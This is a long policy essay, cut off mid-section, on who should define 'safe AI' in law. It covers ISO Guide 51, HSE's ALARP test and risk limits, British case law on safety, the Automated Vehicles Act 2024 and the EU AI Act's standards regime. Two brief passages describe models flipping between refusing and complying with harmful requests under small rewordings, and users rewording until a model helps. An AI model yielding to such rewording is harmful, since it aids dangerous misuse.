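# Who Should Define "Safe AI" in Law, and How Regulators Can Apply the Definition

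## What a law has to settle when it calls an AI system safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps decide who gets a loan and whether a car brakes in time. It also writes software and answers medical questions. Governments that want to limit the harm it can do often pass a law requiring it to be safe, as they already do for factories, medicines and cars. Such a law puts duties on developers, who build AI models and systems, and on deployers, who use them, such as a hospital running a diagnostic tool. A regulator checks whether they comply, and courts settle disputes. The European Union has had an AI law of this general kind since 2024. Britain had none by October 2026, when *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, noted that the Government had not yet brought in the binding rules for the most powerful models that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto.

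A developer cannot comply with the word "safe" on its own. Before anyone can obey the law or enforce it, someone has to decide which harms count, how much risk of those harms is acceptable, and what evidence is enough. (Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.)

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) separates these decisions using the example of an emergency braking system in which a neural network detects pedestrians. The harm is a collision with a pedestrian the network missed. A public authority sets δ, the highest probability of failure it will accept, and ε, the range of conditions in which that limit must hold: glare, a scratched lens, noise from an ageing sensor. Engineers then feed the network many images disturbed in these ways and calculate an upper bound, P, on its true failure rate. The system passes if P ≤ δ.

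Choosing the harms and δ requires value judgements. Those judgements need facts, such as how often failing to detect a pedestrian is fatal and what a better sensor would cost. But people who agree on every fact can still disagree about δ, so no amount of testing will determine it. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which a society accepts because people also want to get around, even though some accidents will always happen below it.

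Whether P is below δ is mostly a technical question, but someone also has to choose how confident the test must be, and a limit that nobody can test is not much use. Levy and Perl borrow aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. If δ were one in a billion per test image, Hoeffding's inequality, which they use to size the test, would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ images at 99% confidence, even if the network never failed. A sharper formula for zero failures still requires about 4.6 billion independent trials. Whoever sets δ therefore has to ask the engineers what they can measure.

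### Which harms count

The UK Government defined AI safety broadly in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park. It acknowledged that the term has no universally agreed definition and described it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". Those harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, economic or of other types. The Government then limited the summit to two risks: misuse, such as a model helping someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic and international work already under way. Narrowing the scope this way was sensible for a two-day meeting, but in a statute it would determine which victims the law protects.

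Researchers have the same disagreement. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad meaning, under which AI safety includes any work aimed at reducing harm from AI. They find that many people in the field would agree if asked, but talk and act as if AI safety were about catastrophic risks from future systems or were a branch of safety engineering, which makes work on bias or privacy look marginal. They argue that the boundary matters because it affects who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach political discussions.

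The argument is stronger for a research field than for a statute. Researchers can make their field as broad as they like, but a regulator with a duty to prevent every harm from AI would overlap with the bodies that already handle data protection, discrimination and medical devices, and might do none of it well. A narrow law can at least define the harms it covers precisely. However, it leaves out people whose injuries are real but not catastrophic, unless another law covers them.

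Safety and security also need separating, or deliberately joining. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), safety concerns unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system, while security deals with deliberate attack. A statute built on that definition could leave out the user who asks a model for help with a cyber attack. The Government's 2023 wording would catch him. (Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, became the AI Security Institute in 2025.)

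Others object to judging safety by the model alone. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. On this view, safety depends on the people, institutions and surroundings in which a system operates. Rough gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works less well for minority ethnic groups. The same software might be safe enough in one hospital but not in another with different patients. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds this approach in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which put independent audits and protection against discrimination under the heading of safe and effective systems. A legislature that accepts the sociotechnical view has to put duties on deployers as well as developers, because developers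 may never see the conditions in which their systems are used.

### How much risk, and who accepts it

Engineers have a standard definition of how much risk is compatible with safety. It comes from Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), in which ISO and the IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards, instruct committees on how to write about safety. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as the same thing.

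A safe product still carries some risk. ISO and the IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they advise standards writers to name the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". Legislators could apply the same advice to AI systems.

The word "accepted" is a problem because Guide 51 never identifies who does the accepting. It lists things on which the judgement can rest, including the values of society, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost-effectiveness. In practice, whoever carries out the risk assessment decides, and Guide 51 allows that to be either the committee drafting the standard or the manufacturer using it. Neither is accountable to voters. A statute that only copied the definition would leave the decision with them, or with the judge in the first lawsuit. It would also restrict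 which harms count, since Guide 51 limits harm to health, property and the environment and does not mention discrimination or privacy.

Older industries have set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the aircraft makers, sets that limit. Levy and Perl find no comparable number in any major framework for regulating AI.

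### Why general-purpose models are harder to define as safe

Guide 51 tells assessors to begin with a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. This approach suits a deployed system, meaning an AI product used for a particular task in a particular setting. Assessors can state what an emergency brake is for and list the conditions it will meet. A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, has no single intended use. Its explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nursing student or someone planning an attack. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the user's instructions and on the tools and systems connected to it.

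The model also changes. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates a system or its operating conditions change. For the brake, that means repeating a known test. It is much less clear what the repeat test should contain for a model that its developer revises several times a year and people use for thousands of purposes. In work by Stanovsky and colleagues, which Levy and Perl cite, even minor changes of wording or format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%.

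Other companies then build on the original developer's model. A firm might train it further on its own data, connect it to customer records and sell the result to a bank. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to tell producers from users, and that there is no standard way to list what depends on what. When the bank's system goes wrong, the original developer can say it never intended that use, and the bank can say it never saw inside the model.

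Lawmakers can partly work around this. They can regulate the system at the point of use, where the setting is known, but then the law doesn't apply to a dangerous model until somebody deploys it in a setting the law covers. Or they can regulate the model using a proxy for risk, such as what it can do (a capability threshold) or how much computing power went into training it. Ziosi and colleagues object that capabilities mostly show that a harm is possible. How likely the harm is also depends on outside facts, such as who wants to cause it.

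### Where the definition sits in the law

A legal definition can sit at several levels, and British road law has most of them. At the top is an Act of Parliament. Section 81 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* makes it unlawful to drive faster than 30 miles per hour on a restricted road (roughly, one with street lights). The section also lets ministers change the limit by order, which is a form of secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under a power in an Act). Both Houses of Parliament must approve an order made by the Secretary of State. The Welsh Ministers used the power in the *Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order 2022*, which cut the limit in Wales to 20 miles per hour from 17 September 2023 without a new Act.

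The next layer is a code of practice, such as the Highway Code. Section 38 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* lets the Secretary of State revise the Code after consulting representative organisations, though either House can block most changes within forty days. Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, but any party to a court case can use the breach as evidence for or against liability. Technical standards, written by committees of specialists, supply measurements and test methods. They usually bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. The lowest layer is guidance, in which a regulator or department explains how it interprets the law. Officials can generally change a definition faster in a lower layer, with less scrutiny from Parliament.

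At any layer, the drafter also has to choose between a precise rule and an open test. Lawyers call the open test a "standard", which is different from a technical standard. The speed limit is a rule, but Parliament used a standard for careless driving. Under section 3ZA of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person drives carelessly if their driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". A court decides afterwards what that driver would have done.

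Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because the lawmaker has to do the thinking in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because each person must guess what the law demands and each court must work it out again. Suppose that a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and that a standard costs S and s (the notation is not Kaplow's). After n applications the rule is cheaper if

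n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Drivers make decisions about speed millions of times a day, so setting a numerical speed limit soon saves more work than it takes. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

Whether a rule or a standard works better depends on the AI system. A rule seems to suit a diagnostic tool used in thousands of clinics. A standard seems to suit the most capable models, because only a handful of companies train them and their methods change quickly. A detailed rule would take a lot of work to write for the few times it would be used, and it might soon be out of date. But a standard gets much of its meaning from cases that arise after something has gone wrong, which is a bad way to learn if the harm is an engineered virus.

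Careful driving also works as a legal standard because magistrates have a fair idea of what careful drivers do. Even so, Parliament had to add a separate standard for police drivers, and courts now compare them with a competent and careful constable who has had the same prescribed training. People don't yet agree on what a competent and careful AI developer would do. Courts could still borrow one useful feature of the driving standard, which considers what the particular driver knew as well as what he should have known. A similar standard for AI would count a developer's private test results against it if it ignored them.

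### Who could decide, and how to compare them

The candidates for defining "safe" each have a plausible claim to at least part of the job.

| Definer | How it would define "safe" | Main attraction | Main worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Writes harms or limits into an Act | Voters can remove its members | Slow to amend, short of technical staff |
| Minister | Makes secondary legislation | Quick, and answerable to Parliament | Political pressure and lobbying |
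| Regulator | Sets limits, issues codes and guidance | Specialist staff who see many cases | Unelected, and may grow close to the industry |
| Court | Interprets the words case by case | Independent, and hears both sides | Must wait for someone to sue or prosecute |
| Standards body | Drafts technical standards | Engineering detail | Companies can afford to send more people |
| Developer | Sets its own thresholds | Knows its model best | Profits from a lenient answer |
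| Public | Responds to consultations or sits on panels | Bears the risk | Hard to consult often or on technical detail |

Six tests help compare the options for who defines "safe." Accountability means that voters, directly or through Parliament, can remove or overrule whoever decides. Expertise means knowledge of both the technology and the harm, since a virologist may know more than a programmer about whether a model's advice is dangerous. Independence means freedom from the influence of anyone who would gain from a particular answer, including a minister who has promised investment. Speed is how soon the definition can be updated for a new model, and certainty is whether developers can tell in advance if they comply. Openness to challenge means that the people affected can see the reasons for a decision and contest it.

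These tests conflict. For example, a minister who can change a threshold in a week gives developers less certainty and objectors less time. Expertise matters most for judging evidence, and accountability matters most for deciding how much risk other people must bear, so a law can assign these decisions to different people. Levy and Perl leave the testing to engineers but insist that someone other than the developer set the acceptable failure rate, publicly and in advance. Developers' own safety policies do not always include even consultation on what level of risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about this.

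## 1949 to 2024: how British law has defined "safe" for workplaces, products and self-driving cars

British safety law rarely sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Parliament usually writes a duty in general terms and leaves regulators and courts to decide what it requires in each case. The most important of these terms is "reasonably practicable", which lawyers still interpret using a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine.

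### The mine roof and the 1974 Act

Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, the Barbados Labour Department's digest of workplace cases. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable, according to a summary of the case by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr (2017).

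In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled for a miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to remove it. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows. An owner may therefore have to pay for a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

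The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, bases its instructions to inspectors on this case. HSE ignores whether a company can afford a precaution, so a start-up must meet the same standard as a multinational. It counts only the costs that the precaution makes necessary, minus any savings. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as safe.

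The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the same test to almost every workplace. Section 2 requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 sets a similar duty towards other people whom the business might endanger. Section 6 places duties on companies that design, make or supply equipment for use at work, including a firm that sells an AI-controlled machine to a factory.

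Breaking these duties is a crime, and section 40 makes the crime easier to prove. The prosecutor has to show that the defendant failed to protect people from a real risk. The defendant then has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, so gaps in the evidence on that point count against the defendant. If an AI law contained the same clause, a developer that skipped an affordable evaluation would have to justify that decision, and the regulator would not have to prove what the evaluation would have found.

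That is a harsh rule for a new technology. A coal owner could call mining engineers to explain what other pits did, but an AI developer might have to prove that no better safeguard existed while researchers were publishing new ones every month. However, the developer usually holds the test results and training records and employs the staff who understand them, so a regulator that had to prove the whole case would depend on its opponent for most of the evidence.

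### HSE's limits on the risk of death

HSE does publish some numbers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which dates from 2001, divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For the risk of death to one person, the boundaries are:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's guideline |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public |
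| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable for both |

HSE rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, with rare exceptions. People can tolerate a risk in the middle region for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, but only if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The duty to reduce risk also applies in the lowest region, although HSE would not usually press for further reductions there.

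HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. HSE can still act when the average risk is low. The average risk of dying from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, often young people.

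HSE proposed that a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The limit comes from the case of a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements. Officials later turned this political judgement about one place into a general guideline. HSE (2025) is reviewing its instructions to inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind these regions.

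### Working out whether a safeguard is reasonably practicable

In the tolerable region, a company can compare the cost of a safeguard with this limit:

lives expected to be saved × value per life × disproportion factor

Suppose a warehouse uses an AI-controlled vehicle to move pallets, and ten people work around it. In any year, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing each of them. A separate laser scanner, which cuts the power when someone comes too close, would remove 90% of that risk for the ten years the vehicle lasts. The expected number of lives saved is 10 people × 0.0001 per year × 0.9 × 10 years, or 0.009.

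HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, in 2025 prices. Multiplying by 0.009 gives a benefit of £20,376. The disproportion factor is how many times the benefit a cost can be before it becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for the public when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. HSE gave these figures to the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in 1987. With a factor of 3, the limit is £61,128, so the warehouse must buy a scanner that costs £45,000, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but could refuse one that costs £90,000.

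An inspector might not accept that refusal, however. The 1 in 10,000 is an estimate, and estimates for new software can be badly wrong. If the true risk is three times higher, the limit rises to £183,384 and the owner must buy the £90,000 scanner. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost less than three times the limit is not compelling evidence against the safeguard. An owner who knows less about the software may therefore have to take more precautions.

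Counting non-fatal injuries would raise the limit further. If scanners were already established good practice for such vehicles, the owner could not use this calculation to justify not fitting one, unless it had an alternative that was clearly at least as effective. The factors are rules of thumb. HSE has no formula for choosing them, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance.

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), some of them at HSE, tried a related calculation in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). They trained a machine-learning model to find defects in X-ray pictures of welds and tested it on 246 pictures. It classified 2 of the 64 cracked welds and 7 of the 45 porous ones as sound. They treated its error rates as uncertain, within a range that would narrow with more testing, and compared the expected cost of having a human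 inspect everything, relying on the model alone, and having a human check whenever the model flags a serious defect.

The best choice depended on the share of welds that were sound and the type of defect in the rest. If all the defects were cracks, sending only the serious reports to a human was best when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. If they were all porosity, the threshold was 82.4%. The same classifier could therefore be worth using on one construction project and not on another, even though its task was narrow and Di Francesco and colleagues could measure its mistakes.

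### Is safety absolute, or does it change with the times?

An employer must make a workplace safe only so far as is reasonably practicable. Courts may still have to decide what "safe" means, and the UK Supreme Court split 3–2 on that question in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, at 15. For 18 years the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over the working day, and it slightly damaged her hearing. She relied on section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep every workplace "safe", so far as was reasonably practicable. Her employer relied on a 1972 Department of Employment code of practice, which set a limit of 90 decibels, about three times the sound energy of 85. The code warned that this limit would not remove all risk, because some people's hearing is more easily damaged.

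From 1976, a British Standard explained how to estimate the share of workers who would be harmed at each noise level. It set no maximum tolerable exposure, on the ground that this meant weighing risk against other factors, and referred readers to the Government's code. The technical experts estimated the harm and left a public authority to decide how much risk was acceptable.

The trial judge rejected Mrs Baker's claim. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that what is objectively safe cannot change with time. If noise of 85 decibels had deafened a worker, her workplace had been unsafe for her, even though an official body had called the risk acceptable. On that view, Mrs Baker's employer was liable from January 1978.

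The Supreme Court restored the judge's decision. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, wrote that "there is no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety." He thought a court should apply the knowledge and standards of the time, because otherwise it would punish employers under whatever view prevailed at trial. Lord Dyson added that a clear code published by a government department and based on up-to-date expert advice is likely to settle which risks are acceptable. Employers can rely on the code until they know, or ought to know, that it is out of date.

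Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented, though neither believed that "safe" meant free from every conceivable risk. Lord Kerr thought that an unsafe place does not become safe because people believe it is. He would have judged safety on present knowledge and considered what the employer could have known at the time only when deciding what was reasonably practicable. Mrs Baker's employer would still have lost, because the code contained a warning of the danger and ear protectors were cheap. Lord Clarke pointed out that industry and its regulators had changed how much risk they were willing to disregard, though the science had hardly changed since 1970.

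Lord Clarke's point should worry anyone writing an official threshold for AI. The noise code protected average employers from liability until 1 January 1990, long after evidence of harm below 90 decibels was published. A government threshold for a model's dangerous capabilities could protect developers in the same way, and the evidence behind it would probably go out of date much sooner.

However, the majority did not let every employer rely on the code. Two companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, understood the risk below 90 decibels by early 1983, and the UK Supreme Court held them potentially liable from 1985. Courtaulds lobbied against a stricter European limit because of the cost while its own lawyers and medical officer were recommending ear protectors. Under the majority's reasoning, large AI developers with their own test results would resemble Courtaulds more than the average knitting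 firm.

The case also left unsettled whether the cost of a precaution must far outweigh the risk before the precaution stops being "reasonably practicable". Lord Mance called the requirement for a substantial disproportion between cost and risk an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the 1961 Act, whereas Lord Kerr accepted that the disproportion had to be gross. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before Lord Mance's remark but not the remark itself, and the court did not need to settle the point to reach its result. HSE still uses gross disproportion. If Parliament wants the same bias towards safety in an AI law, it would do better to write that bias into the new Act than to rely on "reasonably practicable" alone.

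### Consumer products

The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 define a "safe product" as one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Those risks must also be "considered to be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection". Anyone applying the definition must consider the product's characteristics, its effect on other products, its labels and instructions, and the people at risk, especially children and the elderly.

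This definition is less strict than the duty on employers in one respect. An employer who could reasonably make a workplace safer must do so, but under the Regulations a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one is feasible or already on sale. Like Guide 51, the definition does not specify who decides whether the risks are acceptable. In practice, enforcement officers decide first, and courts can overrule them.

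The definition fits an AI-powered toy well enough but not a website chatbot. It was clearly written with physical goods in mind, since the characteristics it lists include composition, packaging and instructions for assembly.

### Self-driving cars

Britain already has a statutory definition of safety for one kind of AI system. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle to drive without anyone monitoring it, provided it can do so "safely and legally". Section 1 defines "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", which by itself leaves "acceptably safe" undefined.

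Under section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the minister must write a Statement of Safety Principles and use it to assess whether vehicles are safe. Parliament required the principles to aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall than there would be without the vehicles. The minister must consult interested organisations and lay the Statement before Parliament, where either House can stop it. Once vehicles are in use, the minister must monitor their performance and report on it every year.

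The Department for Transport called for evidence on the Statement in June 2025, when the Government expected to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no car would be driving under an authorisation based on the benchmark by the end of 2026.

The benchmark is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose that all drivers together cause five deaths per billion miles and that careful, competent drivers cause two (the numbers are invented). Self-driving cars that caused three would save lives if they replaced average drivers, but they would fail the test. Keeping them off the road would mean more deaths, which is a serious argument for a lower standard. The argument for the higher standard is that pedestrians did not choose to share the road with a company's software, and may reasonably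 expect it to drive at least as well as the law requires a person to drive.

The Act leaves the minister to decide how to measure cars against the benchmark, subject to Parliament's veto over the Statement. Accident statistics cover all drivers, so officials must estimate how the careful ones perform, then decide how much test driving is enough to show that a car matches them. They must also choose whether to count all deaths together or look separately at children and cyclists, since a car could do well on average and still be worse than a human at noticing a child.

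Still, this is a good division of labour. Parliament made the main value judgement in words that voters can understand, a minister answers for the detail, and engineers can change the tests without a new Act.

### General-purpose models and catastrophic harm

The driving benchmark works because courts already know what careful driving looks like. Similar benchmarks might suit AI systems that take over an established job, such as reading X-rays or checking contracts. A general-purpose model has no single human counterpart. A careful and competent chemist would refuse to help a stranger make a nerve agent, but a model answers questions from millions of strangers, some of whom will keep rewording the request until it works.

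Reasonable practicability looks more promising, because it can apply to any activity without comparing it with human performance. As worded, section 3 of the 1974 Act might already apply to a British developer whose model exposed the public to physical danger, though it would not cover discrimination or loss of privacy. But the test normally relies on accepted good practice and a usable estimate of the risk, and both are scarce for frontier models.

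HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that in the "great majority" of cases, inspectors can decide by comparing what a company does with good practice that HSE and interested groups have already agreed. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. There are few frontier AI developers, and if regulators simply adopted their current practices, those companies would be writing the standard for their own conduct. Where good practice is missing or out of date, HSE uses cost-benefit analysis, which requires a numerical estimate of the risk.

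HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Eliminating that risk would be worth £9,283 over 25 years, at 2003 values. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend only about £93,000. The explosion is so unlikely that this sum is lower than many people would expect for preventing 20 deaths.

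Suppose that a model might help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. If the chance of that is one in a million per year, the expected loss is about £2.3 million a year at HSE's current value per life. A factor of 10 would then justify spending up to £23 million a year to remove the risk. If the chance is one in a thousand, the limit rises to £23 billion a year. Nobody can say with much confidence which estimate is closer. The value per life is also an average for individual workplace accidents, so it would understate the cost of a disaster that overwhelmed hospitals and stopped trade.

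HSE's limit for multiple deaths doesn't help much either. HSE meant it for major industrial sites. If the limit were scaled in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, a disaster killing a million people would be tolerable only if its chance was below 1 in 100 million per year, and no practical test could show that an AI model's risk was that low.

The reply is that the test was designed for incomplete knowledge. HSE expects companies to use the best scientific evidence or, where there is none, the best scientific advice. It also expects a larger disproportion factor as the danger grows, partly to allow for rough estimates. Under section 40, the defendant must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so any remaining doubt counts against the defendant. Britain has also used open-ended duties for sciences that were still developing. Regulations made in 2000, for example, required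 laboratories working with genetically modified organisms to follow good microbiological practice as knowledge developed.

This reply is convincing for safeguards that are cheap compared with the danger. Suppose better screening of biology questions would cost a developer £5 million a year and remove most of the pandemic risk. The screening would be reasonably practicable on either estimate, so a court would not have to choose between them. The same may be true of many useful precautions, such as protecting a model from theft or testing it before release.

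It is less convincing for expensive decisions, such as delaying a model for a year or not training it, where the two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. Reasonable practicability is also mainly a test of how to carry on an activity. Under HSE's instructions, if a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, inspectors could use the test only to make that design safer, not to stop the business going ahead. To forbid the activity, HSE would need to find the remaining risk intolerable, which requires someone to set an upper limit on risk.

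### Who sets acceptable risk in other industries

In other dangerous industries, a public body usually decides how much risk is acceptable. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. It found that government agencies in all four commonly set the limit by weighing the technology's benefits against its harms. Companies then have to show that their products meet the limit, and government or independent inspectors check at the start and again later.

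The agencies use different kinds of limits. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. The US Food and Drug Administration uses acceptable daily intakes for chemicals in food and maximum levels for pesticide residues. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation relies less on numbers. It requires operators to submit a safety case showing that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and it judges each plant individually.

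Before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments with loosely defined limits. Their comparison is good evidence that letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable is unusual, but weaker evidence that a regulator could set a numerical limit for AI now. Engineers and chemists know how to define and measure reactor core damage and pesticide residue, but there is no agreed equivalent for a general-purpose model.

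The older industries did not begin with good limits either. Behrens and Özcan note that governments often introduced them only after a disaster caught the public's attention. The United States, for example, passed safety legislation for its federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. The British nuclear regulator's approach suggests that a government can take the decision away from the companies without waiting for precise probabilities. It can require each developer to justify the remaining risk, and give a public body the power to reject the justification.

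## 1985 to 2026: European law states the aim and standards bodies write the detail

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems mainly as products and relies on a method that European governments adopted in 1985, after years of negotiating technical rules one product at a time. Under this "New Approach", legislation contains only "essential requirements", which state what a product must achieve, and private standards bodies write the technical detail. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

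The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks a recognised standards body to draft a harmonised standard. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee called JTC 21. The Commission checks the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity: authorities take its product to meet the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. (Britain kept a similar system after Brexit, with "designated standards".)

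Toy safety rules show why this works. EU law forbids toys for children under three to have small parts that a child could choke on. The matching standard describes a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, and a loose part fails if it fits inside. Legislators decided that young children should be protected and left the diameter to engineers. If a manufacturer and an inspector disagree about a part, a laboratory can quickly settle the dispute by testing it in the cylinder.

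AI standards are harder to write because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and nobody has yet found an equivalent of the cylinder test for discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites two French academics who found that no earlier law had used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded to the group that this "might appear as a new challenge", and said it had asked the standards bodies to bring in expertise on rights.

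### A recruitment tool under the AI Act

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company, which the Act calls the provider, must meet requirements before it can sell the software.

Article 9 requires a risk management system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether employers use the tool as intended or misuse it in predictable ways. It must then reduce those risks, first through better design as far as technically feasible, then through other safeguards, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. These measures are sufficient when the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

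Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, or by what criteria. In practice the provider decides first, because it carries out the assessment. Suppose its tests show that the tool shortlists 20% of men and 17% of equally qualified women. Engineers can measure that gap and try to narrow it, but they can't determine by measurement whether a gap of three percentage points, or even one, is acceptable.

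It is also an odd question to ask about a right. Most people accept that warehouse work carries some risk of back injury, but they would be less willing to accept a fixed amount of discrimination against women. Equality law allows employers to justify some practices that put women at a disadvantage, but a court examines the justification. Under Article 9, a software supplier makes the first judgement for every employer that buys its product.

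Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform, but only with the requirements that the standard covers. A provider can use another method, but must then show for itself that its system meets the requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore expects most companies to follow the standards, which will in practice define "safe" for those companies.

Under Article 40, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law, whereas under British workplace law doubt counts against the employer. The presumption is reasonable if the standard is strict and complete. If the standard is weak, the regulator has to show that a company can follow it and still break the law.

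Article 41 lets the Commission take over the definition from the private standards bodies and write its own "common specifications" if those bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely to appear within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption, and a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

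Article 43 determines who checks the result. The recruitment company assesses its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and no outsider has to examine the software before it goes on sale. The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must use a "notified body", an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. AI in a medical device goes through the device's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body too. (For general-purpose models, the Act relies on a separate code of practice.)

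National authorities can investigate a system after it goes on sale, and they can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk rules. But before fining the recruitment company over its three-point gap, an authority would have to explain why the gap was unacceptable.

### How courts made standards part of EU law

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice changed the legal status of harmonised standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked after its builder laid the floors on crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the rock's supplier for breach of contract. A harmonised standard covered that kind of rock, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a document that a private body had written.

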